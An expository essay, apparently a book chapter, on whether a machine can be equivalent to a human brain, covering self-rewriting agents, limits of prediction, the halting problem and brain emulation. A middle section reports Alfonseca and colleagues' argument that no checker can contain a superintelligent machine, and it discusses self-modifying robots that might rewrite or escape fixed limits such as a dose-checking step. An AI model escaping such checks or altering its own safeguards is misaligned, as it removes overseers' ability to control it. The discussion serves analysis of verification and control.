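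The contrast is useful, but a floppy disk is an optimistic estimate. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, roughly 500 times what a floppy disk holds, and nobody knows how much of it is needed to build a brain. A genome also needs a cell to read it, so a complete description would have to include the chemistry that turns genes into a brain. Newborn brains are not blank either, because by birth they have been active for months and have learned to recognise the mother's voice.

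Researchers in developmental robotics build machines that acquire abilities through their own activity. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes Darwin VII, a wheeled robot with a camera, microphones and a gripper that could "taste" metal blocks by measuring how well they conducted electricity. Its simulated brain had about 20,000 neuronal units and 450,000 connections. Striped blocks tasted good and blocks with blobs tasted bad. After about ten encounters, the robot recognised them by sight, and more than 90 per cent of the time it gripped the striped blocks and backed away from the others. Edelman notes that an identical Darwin VII with a different history would develop its own pattern of neural activity, much like the identical thermostats with different owners.

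Turing recognized that a machine could not be brought up exactly like a child. Without legs, it could not go and fill the coal scuttle, and at school the other children would make fun of it. He thought the education of the deaf and blind author Helen Keller showed that such differences need not prevent a machine from learning, provided teacher and pupil could communicate somehow. Such an education may be enough for general ability, but not for a copy of Ruth. To become Ruth at forty, a child machine would need her initial brain and her experiences, most of which nobody recorded.

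Another way to test the proposal is to give a machine only as much data as a child gets. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures from the child's videos, the network picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. Models can learn a good deal of English grammar from that much text. The smallest models in the plasticity experiment were trained on 400 times as much text in their first cycle.

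These results weaken the argument that machines can learn language only from far more data than any child receives, but they don't show that machines learn it the way children do. The child with the camera decided where to look, what to pick up and when to ask for something, while the network learned from recordings of those decisions. A better test of learning equivalence would compare the order in which children and machines master different words, the mistakes they make and how they respond to correction. Some theorists argue that finding a human-like learner by training is computationally intractable, but that is a separate question from whether a given machine learns like a human.

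### Machines that rewrite their own code

A child machine learns by a procedure that somebody else designed, but a more advanced design could let the machine improve that procedure. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with one program that interacts with the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what is known about its surroundings, the costs of its actions and what counts as success. The proof searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that installing it now would lead to more expected success than leaving the software unchanged. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new code, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

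"Leaving the software unchanged" includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A valid proof therefore shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that, relative to its axioms and resources, the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

The machine's weak point is its reliance on proofs. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine can't make good changes whose value it can't prove. The practical problem is even greater, because nobody has the axioms about how patients, visitors and doctors behave that a robot nurse would need before it could adopt a better order for its rounds.

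*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. The agent examines its own failures on a set of programming tasks, then proposes and makes a change to its code. The system tests the new version and adds it to an archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of a later version, though high scorers with few descendants are most likely to be chosen.

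After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had started to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed. Keeping poor versions also helped, because two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench had scored lower than their own parents.

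But the agent's language model never changed, and neither did the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The machine's improvements were closer to giving a programmer better tools and working habits than to giving them a new brain.

Several systems have since built on it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well their descendants do rather than by their own scores. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent found this way and running on GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of the tasks in the SWE-Lite benchmark, matching the best hand-designed agents.

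In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure itself editable. In the 2025 system, a fixed, hand-written step determined what each agent should improve. A hyperagent is one program containing both the code that does the task and the code that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. It roughly matched the earlier system's gains in coding and also improved on other tasks. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper, its score rose from 0 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an existing hand-designed system. The starting score is misleading because the first version failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format.

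In a more telling experiment, the researchers moved improvement procedures to a new subject, grading difficult mathematics. The original procedure typically made no progress in 50 rounds, but procedures that had developed during work on paper reviews and simulated robots produced much better graders. The system had therefore learned something general about how to improve, such as keeping a record of what it had tried. However, its language model was still frozen, and people still set the tests. The researchers say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

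### Whether self-modification ends equivalence

A critic could object that a machine that can modify itself without limit cannot be equivalent to a brain, because a brain cannot redesign its own architecture. A person can learn Finnish, but can't decide to double their memory or change the way their synapses learn. If a robot can do these things, it may eventually reach a state that no human brain could reach.

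A self-modifying machine still has a fixed rule to compare with a brain's, contrary to one version of this objection. A program that the machine can rewrite belongs to its state x, and the update rule f stays the same. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats even the proof searcher in Schmidhuber's machine as part of the state. Turing had already called the complete rules of a learning machine "time-invariant" and compared them to the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws change, although the Constitution can be amended too. The machine's power is also limited, because its hardware restricts how much it can store and how fast it can run.

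A better version of the objection is that, even granting this, the machine's rule and the brain's allow different changes. Whether that difference matters depends on the claim. If the robot nurse would enlarge its memory only when it was full, which would take thirty years, the ability would make no difference to a claim about its behaviour over one year. The copy of Ruth has to meet a higher standard because the firm promised an internal match, and a copy that could double its memory would have states with no counterpart in her brain. The firm would have to disable that ability, or at least show that the copy could not use it under the conditions in the claim.

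Too little self-modification would also be a problem. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a machine with human-like autonomy must be able to revise its own goals and how it evaluates its actions. That seems right for Ruth, who might give up a career at fifty because she no longer cares about it. A copy with fixed goals could not do the same. But Yamada's category of self-modification includes ordinary learning and development as well as rebuilding any internal function. The human examples are much stronger evidence that a copy must be able to change its mind than that it must be able to redesign its memory.

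The critic also has to decide how to treat changes made from outside. Human brains are open to some of these, since people take medicines and surgeons can implant devices. But installing new abilities in a robot through a software update doesn't show that the robot can learn them. *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes* (Weng, 2018) proposes that once a developmental machine begins learning, nobody may alter its insides directly, and all teaching must go through its senses and limbs. This rule is a sensible condition for a test of learning, although Weng only sketches the proofs for his larger claims about what such a machine can learn.

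The firm's best reply to the critic is to limit its claim of equivalence to a period or to a range of changes. Suppose the two learners both have a learning rate of 0.1, the tolerance is 0.05, and one of them rewrites its rate to 0.2 after five rewards. After the sixth reward their estimates differ by 0.03, so they still match. After the seventh they differ by just over 0.05, so they are no longer equivalent. The rewrite doesn't make the claim that they were equivalent until then false.

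A change in learning rate can also fall within the human range. People seem to learn faster from each event when their surroundings become less stable. If both learners raised their rates in response to the same events, they would remain equivalent. The test should therefore permit the changes that the brain in question can make, rather than ban self-modification in general.

For the robot nurse, the firm could add to its claim:

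> During the year, the robot may change its notes, its routines and what it has learned on the ward. It must not change its goals, its memory size or its learning procedure, and the firm will not install updates.

A claim about Ruth's copy over five years would have to allow its goals to change, because hers might. In either case, the judge could not simply read the program and list every change it will ever make, because no general method can do that for all programs. The firm would have to either block the forbidden changes or record every change and have the robot retested after any that fell outside the range.

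## Judging whether an equivalent machine could be predicted and controlled

Suppose a firm supplies a hospital with a robot nurse, and can predict everything the robot will do and make it do anything else instead. Many people would then doubt that the robot is equivalent to a person, because nobody can predict and control a human nurse so completely. But if the firm can't predict or control the robot, it's hard to see how it could vouch for the robot on a ward full of patients.

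Prediction and control are separate abilities, and the firm could have either one in part, which this dilemma overlooks. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without controlling them, and a rider can steer a horse without knowing where it will put each hoof. Predicting a system means working out its later states from its present state x, its update rule f and its inputs I. Influencing it only takes an input that changes what it does. Full control is much more demanding, because some sequence of inputs must produce each result someone might want.

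Being predictable to somebody else doesn't make a robot unlike a person, because other people can sometimes predict a choice that feels open to the person making it. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) recalls lunches at a restaurant in Santa Fe where he studied the menu at length and felt that anything was possible, but always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order.

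### Forecasts that the agent hears

A very simple machine can make even a perfect forecaster wrong. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box takes in a forecast of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later, so a forecaster who knew both and could calculate without limit ought to be able to tell which light will flash. But any forecast given to the box will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

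Some announced forecasts do come true. In *Man as a Mechanism*, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay (1960) imagined a super-scientist who describes someone's brain and shows them the description. If the description concerns their breathing, reading it may change how fast they breathe, but the scientist can allow for that. Suppose a forecast of p breaths a minute makes Ruth breathe 9 + p/2 times a minute. A forecast of 12 is wrong, because she then takes 15 breaths, but a forecast of 18 is right. No forecast announced to the box can be right, because "red" makes it flash green and "green" makes it flash red.

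MacKay thought the scientist would face the same problem with the part of Ruth's brain that takes in the description. Any description of that part would be out of date as soon as she believed it. He concluded that, for Ruth, her decision is "logically indeterminate", and that the description isn't really the truth about her, even if it is accurate while the scientist keeps it secret.

MacKay is right that Ruth can't believe such a description without making it false, but it can still be true. Similarly, "Ruth hasn't heard about her surprise party" is true until someone tells her. His argument also applies better to a full description of her brain than to a forecast of her choice. If the scientist tells her that she will order tea, she can believe it and still order tea.

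Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to create the paradox without an announcement. He imagined a person who badly wants to avoid being predicted and has all the predictor's information. This avoider repeats the predictor's calculation, learns the prediction and does something else. Scriven inferred that some human choices cannot be predicted even in principle.

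Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculations, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculations. Suppose each needs at least one more unit of computing than the other has. A predictor with 100 units can then predict an avoider with 99 but not one with 101, and no pair of amounts lets both finish. If each needed only 10 units plus half of what the other has, both could finish with 20 units each. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that the requirements are ever compatible in this way, and they took the strangeness of Scriven's conclusion as a reason to think the requirements are not. Without the assumption that both can finish, a predictor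 with enough computing power can predict any particular avoider.

Their reply doesn't help a forecaster who has to announce the forecast. Ismael points out that extra speed is then useless, because the box always acts after receiving the forecast. But Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that the forecaster can still store a correct prediction in memory and merely be unable to reveal it without making it false. For example, a forecaster who plans to tell the box "red" can privately write down "green" and be right.

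The paradox therefore limits what a forecaster can announce, but does not refute determinism. The box is itself deterministic, since it always responds to the same forecast in the same way. Takács argues that the paradox shows determinism to be self-contradictory, but the contradiction comes from requiring the forecaster to tell the box the forecast and still be right. Dorst adds in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that an intelligence outside the universe could predict the box without difficulty, because its forecast would never reach the box.

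The firm can similarly forecast what a stubborn robot will do, as long as the robot doesn't learn of the forecast in time to defy it. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael, 2016) treats people's ability to defy a forecast as a kind of freedom compatible with deterministic laws. But that ability is poor evidence that a robot resembles a person, because a box with two lights can also defy a forecast.

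### Foreseeing one's own decision

It might seem that Ruth, or a robot, should be better than anyone else at forecasting her own decisions. Lloyd argues that there is a limit to this. He uses the word "decider" for anything that answers questions by a process a computer could simulate. To keep things simple, every question has a yes-or-no answer, and a decider that hasn't answered within a time limit counts as having answered no. We can then list all the deciders and their answers in a table, which might begin like this:

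| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Decider 3 | No | Yes | **No** |

We can imagine a contrary decider that reverses the answers on the diagonal. It answers no to question 1, no to question 2, yes to question 3, and so on. It therefore differs from every decider in the table on at least one question.

Suppose a method could predict any decider's answer within the time limit. The contrary decider could use that method, reverse the result and still answer in time. It would then have its own row in the table, and on the diagonal it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so no such method exists. Any method that works for all deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider does.

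Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that can simulate other deciders, including themselves. Such a decider has no general way to predict its own decision that is faster than making it.

Lloyd's proof shows only that a general method of forecasting decisions must sometimes be slow. Some decisions can still be forecast with less work than it takes to make them, although Lloyd sometimes writes as if none could. If a robot counts to a billion and then always answers yes, for example, anyone who reads its program can foresee the answer immediately. Lloyd's wife could likewise predict what he would order without simulating his brain.

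The proof also concerns the number of steps in a calculation, so a faster computer could carry out the same steps and finish first. Lloyd himself imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and shows them their decision before they have made it. The firm might be able to do that to its robot even though the robot can't do it to itself. Lloyd argues that the limit applies to human deciders too. If so, a robot that has to think a decision through to learn what it will decide is no different from Ruth in this respect.

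### What no program can tell about every program

Lloyd's time limit ensures that there is always an answer to predict. Without one, a program might run forever. For example, a program that counts upwards until it reaches the largest number never stops, since there is no largest number. In the 1930s Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop.

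To see why, suppose that someone has written a program H that can do it. Given any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly reports either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, C, which takes the text of a program and follows three steps:

1. Use H to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If H reports "stops", loop forever.
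3. If H reports "runs forever", stop.

When C runs on its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it stops, and stops if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist. Dorst notes the parallel with the paradox of predictability, since C makes H wrong in the same way that the box with two lights makes its forecaster wrong.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They define containing such a machine as stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise. Containment requires a checker that can tell whether any given program, with any given input, will do harm.

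Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can always detect whether a program will harm someone. Harmful instructions can be added to the end of any program that can't harm anyone by itself. The combined program reaches those instructions only if the original program stops, so a checker that could always detect harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Since a superintelligent machine could presumably run any program, they conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

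The same method proves a more general result, Rice's theorem. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, such as printing the word "morphine" at some point, no checker can tell for every program whether it has that behavior. To prove this for "morphine", we can take any program P that prints nothing and write a new program that runs P and then prints the word. The new program prints "morphine" only if P stops, so the checker would again solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover how programs are written, and a checker can tell, for example, whether a program has more than a thousand lines.

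Rice's theorem also rules out a universal test of behavioural equivalence. If one program prints "ready" and another silently runs a program P before printing "ready", the two behave alike only if P stops, and no method can determine that for every P. So even a judge with the complete programs of two robots would have no test of equivalence guaranteed to work for every pair.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) imagines an intelligent robot that can rewrite its own rules, including one against destroying itself. A harmless-looking change to another rule might later lead the robot to drop that one. To be sure this never happens, it would have to trace every possible series of changes. Eubanks concludes that no single method can determine, for every self-modifying robot, whether it will eventually destroy itself.

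### Proving something about one robot

These theorems rule out methods that work for every program, but the firm has to vouch for only one robot. Eubanks grants that a particular program may be predictable, and quotes the computer scientist Byron Cook, whose team wanted a tool that could prove a program stops and would work for 99.9 per cent of the programs people write.

Alfonseca and colleagues' example of a difficult problem, finding busy beavers, has since shown that particular cases can be solved. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes at least as many symbols before stopping as any other machine of its size. In 2016 the record among machines with five working states belonged to one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody had proved that about 40 other machines run forever, so one of them might have beaten the record. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver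 Challenge settled the last cases and proved that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer. There is still no method that works for machines of every size.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. They argue that it works only for restricted kinds of program, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But some programs in general-purpose languages are easy to check, and a complicated program can have one simple part that guarantees the property that matters.

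For example, suppose the robot's program has a final step that checks every dose and blocks any outside 0 to 10 milligrams before it reaches the pump, and no other part of the program can change or avoid that step. Engineers can prove that the pump never receives a number above 10, even if they don't understand how the robot chooses its doses. They would have to design the program with this proof in mind, and the proof would no longer hold if the robot could rewrite the final step.

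However, the proof covers only the number sent to the pump, and 10 milligrams of some drugs could kill a patient. To prove that the robot never harms anyone, the firm would need an exact description of the patients and how they respond to treatment, much as Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine would need axioms about the ward. For an actual robot, the lack of such a description is probably a greater obstacle than the halting problem.

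A hospital doesn't have such a proof for its human nurses either. Turing observed that a person who follows instructions with paper, pencil and rubber can in effect carry out any computation, so the theorems apply to people's behaviour too. The hospital can't predict every sentence a nurse says, but it vouches for her because it has good reason to believe she will rarely make a serious mistake. Part of that reason is long experience with other nurses, whose brains work much like hers. The firm can't rely on that experience if its robot works differently inside, so it needs more evidence from tests and proofs.

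### How far anyone can control a brain

If the firm's influence over its robot is supposed to count against equivalence, it matters how far anyone can influence a human brain. MacKay describes surgeons electrically stimulating the brains of awake patients. Stimulation at some points made a patient's hand move, and the patient said it had moved by itself. At other points it made a patient say "I'm thirsty", as if the thirst were their own. One woman felt she was suddenly back home and could hear the children playing at the foot of the stairs. The surgeons influenced these patients, but they couldn't produce whatever experience they wanted.

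In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used only pictures to control individual recording sites in monkeys' brains more precisely. They recorded activity in V4, a part of the brain that processes shapes and textures, and used an artificial neural network to predict how each site would respond to an image. A program then adjusted the pixels of new images until the network predicted an especially strong response from a chosen site. The sites typically responded about 40 per cent more strongly to these images than to any of the ordinary images. The researchers also tried to activate one site while keeping others quiet, and partly succeeded.

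This is better evidence for the network than accurate predictions about familiar kinds of image, because the new images looked very different from the ones used to fit it. The control was limited, though. The researchers affected a small number of sites for a fraction of a second, and increasing the activity of a site in V4 is very different from controlling what the monkey does next.

In *Controllability of structural brain networks*, Gu and colleagues (2015) used network control theory, a method from engineering, to study whether a whole brain could be steered. They modeled the brain as a network of regions and used scans to estimate how strongly the regions are connected. In their model, each region's next level of activity is a weighted sum of the network's current activity, plus any outside input. They reported that input to a single region could in theory bring the whole network into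 any state, but that this would be extremely difficult in practice.

A network of two regions shows how both can be true. Only region A receives an outside input, u, and B depends weakly on A:

next A = A/2 + u

next B = B/2 + A/100

A and B start at 0, and the goal is to end with A at 0 and B at 1. An input of 100 raises A to 100. At the next step, B rises to 1 and A would fall to 50, but a second input of −50 brings A to 0. Suitable inputs can produce any other combination, so the network is fully controllable in the engineer's sense. But nobody can use that control if an input of 100 would damage the tissue.

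Tu and colleagues objected in *Warnings and caveats in brain controllability* (2018) that control from one region isn't feasible in practice, and that random networks gave similar results to real brain networks. If so, the results may reveal little that is specific to brains. Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett defended the theoretical result in 2019 and treated the amount of energy control would require as a separate question. Both sides were discussing a linear model, in which doubling an input doubles its effect. Real neurons have thresholds and maximum firing rates, and learning changes their connections, so the model can't establish how controllable a living brain is.

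The evidence suggests that we can influence brains considerably and control a few small targets in them precisely, but it doesn't support anything close to full control. An internally faithful copy of Ruth should be open to the same influences.

### Pausing, resetting and copying

The firm can also switch its robot off for a weekend, restore the state it had last month or load its state into a second body. Nobody can do these things to a human nurse. These differences may be in what the robot does, or only in what others can do to it.

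Pausing the robot temporarily stops its update rule f from running. Resetting it restores an earlier state x, and copying it puts the same state into another machine. None of these changes f or what the robot does while nobody intervenes. A claim about a year on the ward can therefore be true of a robot with a pause button if the claim excludes pausing or nobody presses the button.

A claim of functional equivalence has to specify the range of conditions under which the robot and the nurse are compared. A critic could argue that even an unused stop button makes the two different, because pressing it would stop the robot and the nurse has no such button. But if every possible condition counted, hardly any two things would be functionally equivalent. Strong acid, for example, would affect a brain and a silicon chip differently, and nobody thinks this matters to the robot's work as a nurse.

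The same ability can matter when the claim covers a wider range of situations. If Ruth's heart stops, her brain begins to suffer lasting damage within minutes, whereas her copy could lose power for a year and then resume where it stopped. The two are not equivalent under a claim that covers both kinds of interruption. If the robot can pause or copy itself without help, that ability is part of what it does, and the firm has to mention it in the claim or disable it.

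The robot can also behave differently because it knows about these abilities. A robot that knows the firm saves its state every night might run into a burning ward where a nurse would hesitate. The nurse might do the same if someone could restore her from a backup, in which case she and the robot differ only in their circumstances. A judge could test this by asking the firm to remove the robot's backup, telling the robot that the backup is gone, and seeing whether the robot still takes the risk.

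Copying also makes the robot easier to predict. The firm can load the robot's state into a faster machine, supply the expected inputs and see what happens. The firm has to reproduce any random numbers the robot uses, keep the result from the robot, and know what will happen on the ward, including which patients will arrive. Ismael similarly argues that even a huge collection of facts doesn't guarantee a correct forecast unless it is complete, because something outside it could interfere.

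If someone could copy the state of Ruth's brain as accurately as the robot's, they could forecast her choices in the same way, although tiny copying errors might grow and spoil the forecast if her brain is chaotic. Nobody can currently read her brain's state in nearly that much detail, which is a large part of why she is harder to predict than the robot. A new scanner could make her easier to predict without changing how she thinks or acts.

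## Telling a near copy from an exact one

Suppose a new scanner can read the state of Ruth's brain, and the firm builds her copy from the scan. Every measurement has some error, so the copy starts out slightly different from her, which makes it a near copy. An exact copy would have, at the level considered, the same state and update rule as her brain. How much the difference matters depends on how it changes once both brains are running.

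Copying errors shrink in the adapting thermostat. Suppose the original's target is 20 degrees and the copy's is 20.1. In a room at 20.05 degrees, the copy switches the heating on and the original leaves it off. But each turn of the dial moves the target halfway towards the requested temperature. If both owners ask for 22, the targets become 21 and 21.05, and each further matching request halves the gap.

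### A definition that brains probably fail

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation sets a tolerance for states as well as outputs. If x is the state of the original and X the state of the copy, then

X(0) = x(0) + ε₂

|x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁

Here ε₂ is the error at the start, and ε₁ is the largest difference allowed at any later time. The copy must also have the same update rule. The copied thermostat meets this definition with ε₂ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.2.

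Sandberg and Bostrom admit that chaotic systems fail this test. If two copies of a chaotic system start in slightly different states, the difference grows until they are no more alike than if they had started in unrelated states. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics.

Some assumed numbers show how quickly this could defeat a copy. Suppose the scan is wrong by one part in a million, and the error doubles every 100 milliseconds. After t seconds it is

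0.000001 × 2^(t/0.1)

The error reaches 10 per cent once it has grown 100,000-fold, which takes 16.6 doublings, or about 1.7 seconds. A scanner a thousand times better would start with an error of one part in a billion, but the error would grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings, so the copy would stay within 10 per cent for only about one second longer. Keeping it within 10 per cent of Ruth for a minute would require a starting error smaller than about one part in 10^181.

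### Weather and climate

If these numbers are anywhere near right, no copy can match Ruth moment by moment. It could still match her in character, much as a good model of the atmosphere can reproduce Oxford's climate. The model can show about how often it rains there and that July is warmer than January, even though it can't forecast whether it will rain on a particular afternoon six months from now. The copy might choose different words from Ruth within seconds, yet tell the same kind of joke, lose its temper about the same things and remember the same school.

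Some small errors have lasting effects. A model of the atmosphere that starts with a gust of wind in the wrong place gets only the weather wrong, but one that makes the sun 2 per cent too bright gets the climate wrong too. An error in a neuron's voltage at one instant is like the misplaced gust, because the voltage will be different a few milliseconds later anyway. The strength of a synapse can last for years, so if the scanner reads a whole class of synapses as too strong, the copy may have a different character or be unable to learn as Ruth does. The simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour only after researchers had weakened one class of synapse.

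In a brain that learns, small events can also change lasting dispositions. A chance remark might lead the copy to quarrel with Ruth's sister, and ten years later the copy might be noticeably more bitter than Ruth. But Ruth herself might turn out differently if she lived the same ten years twice, so this difference would not show that the copy was a bad one.

### What one extra pulse can do

Experiments on rats suggest that living brains do amplify small disturbances. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the part of the cortex that responds to the whiskers. They found that one extra pulse in one neuron leads to about 28 extra pulses among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the third round would contain 28³, or about 22,000, extra pulses. Something, presumably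 inhibition, must keep the total down, but the first extra pulse can still change which neurons fire and when.

London and colleagues calculated from this amplification that a neuron's voltage varies by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to what the rat is sensing. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire, rather than in the exact timing of each pulse. That would help the firm, because firing rates are much easier to match than exact timing.

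In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) repeatedly ran a model of rat cortex from the same saved state, which no experimenter can do with a real brain. The model contains 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, along with sources of randomness such as synapses that sometimes fail to pass on a pulse. The researchers first ran it twice from the same complete state with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. When the researchers used the same random numbers in both runs and added a single pulse to one, the runs still diverged completely, though more slowly.

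The two runs with different random numbers began as exact copies, with the same state and the same update rule. So even an exact copy of Ruth would soon diverge from her, unless every random event in her brain also happened in the copy's.

In the same model, the number of times each neuron fired varied much less than you might expect from the rapid divergence. A weak outside signal could also briefly make the timing of pulses reliable again, to within milliseconds. Shared experience might therefore keep bringing Ruth and her copy closer together, much as the same requests bring the two thermostats together. But the model covers only a tiny piece of cortex, and a whole brain could be more or less stable.

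A disturbance in one neuron can even affect what an animal does. Houweling and Brecht (*Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, 2008) trained rats to respond when they felt a weak electrical stimulus to the whisker area of the cortex, then made just one neuron fire a short burst of pulses. On average, this raised the rats' response rate by 5 percentage points over their rate without stimulation. The effect varied greatly from neuron to neuron, and was stronger and more variable for neurons that probably inhibit others. In a follow-up, Borst and Houweling (*Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, 2018) found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can be enough to improve detection.

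These experiments show that a copy can't safely ignore a neuron just because it is one among billions. They don't show that a single neuron often changes an important decision, because the rats had learned to notice very faint stimulation and a burst is more than one stray pulse. The pattern of connections may matter as well. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* proposes that a network can stay stable and still respond to one cell if neurons with many outgoing connections tend to have few incoming ones. A copy with the right number of connections but without this pattern might lose that sensitivity.

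### An error smaller than the noise

Sandberg and Bostrom observe that the brain works despite a good deal of noise. They therefore suggest a less strict standard, under which the model's error must be smaller than the brain's own noise. In practice, nobody could then distinguish the copy's behaviour from something the original might have done.

This is more reasonable than the strict definition, which Ruth herself would fail if she could start the same day twice. But an error smaller than the noise can still build up if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose random events move the strength of a synapse up or down by 1 unit at each step, while a copying error always adds 0.1. After n steps, the random changes have typically moved it by √n, and the error has moved it by 0.1n. Both are 10 after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the random changes amount to about 100 and the error to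 1,000. The brain's tendency to return its neurons to normal activity might correct this drift, but the firm can't assume that it will over five years.

The amount of noise also differs between parts of the brain. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons in mice that were touching things with their whiskers. The number of pulses a neuron fired per touch often varied as little as possible. Neurons fire whole numbers of pulses, so one that averages 1.5 per touch varies least if it fires once on half the touches and twice on the rest. An error that noise would hide elsewhere in the brain could be obvious in such a neuron.

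Some variation only looks like noise. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons follow a deterministic rule, yet their pulses look random and come at different times in each trial. A judge could likewise mistake a pattern in Ruth's behaviour for noise. If she is irritable on some evenings because she has skipped lunch, a copy that is irritable just as often but at random does not match her.

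### When small details can be left out

The firm can leave out details below some level only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that those details don't affect its large-scale behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose light physicists can model accurately without following individual atoms. They think the cut-off in the brain might be at the synapse, where a simple rule for passing on signals and changing strength would replace the detailed chemistry. It might also be lower, where a chemical's concentration can stand in for its individual molecules.

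The firm can leave out molecular details if they act only as noise with stable statistics, even when chaos lets them affect large-scale behaviour. They have that effect if a few molecules determine whether a synapse passes on a pulse and one pulse can change everything that follows. Nolte and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a living brain, a synapse between two neurons of one common type releases its chemical for only about 10 per cent of pulses. If each release is random and independent of the others, a random number generator can replace the molecules. The copy will then do something Ruth could equally well have done, though not what she would have done at that instant.

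The firm would have to match the pattern of releases as well as the average rate. A synapse that releases on every tenth pulse has the same average rate as one with a random 10 per cent chance of releasing on each pulse. But the first always releases once in ten pulses, while the second releases nothing in ten pulses about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

Emulation would fail if the omitted details were specific to Ruth and affected how her brain worked. Suppose her experiences had arranged the proteins in each synapse in a way that affected its releases, and the arrangement couldn't be inferred from the scan. Two synapses that looked identical in the scan would then behave differently, but the model would treat them alike. Adding noise would not help, because the difference between the synapses isn't random. If the same problem arose at every level above the atoms, the firm would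 have to copy the atoms too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable cut-off exists, though models of particular brain processes might still be useful.

### Whether an exact copy is possible

A robot controlled by an ordinary digital computer can be copied exactly, because its stored state is a list of ones and zeros. The firm can duplicate the list and check that every entry matches. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines several digital emulations of one person, each in an identical simulated world and using the same list of random numbers. They would all live exactly the same life, however chaotic their brains were.

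Kent also imagines near copies in which one spot in the person's field of view is briefly the wrong shade, and assumes that this glitch has no later effects. In a chaotic brain, it would probably change what happens later. So it may be easier to run the same digital life twice than to run two lives that differ only in a single glitch.

Nobody can compare two brains entry by entry. If "exact" means identical in every physical detail, the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics is another obstacle. It rules out any physical process that takes a system in an arbitrary, unknown quantum state and produces two systems in that state.

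The simplest example is a qubit, which can be in state 0, in state 1 or in a combination written as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

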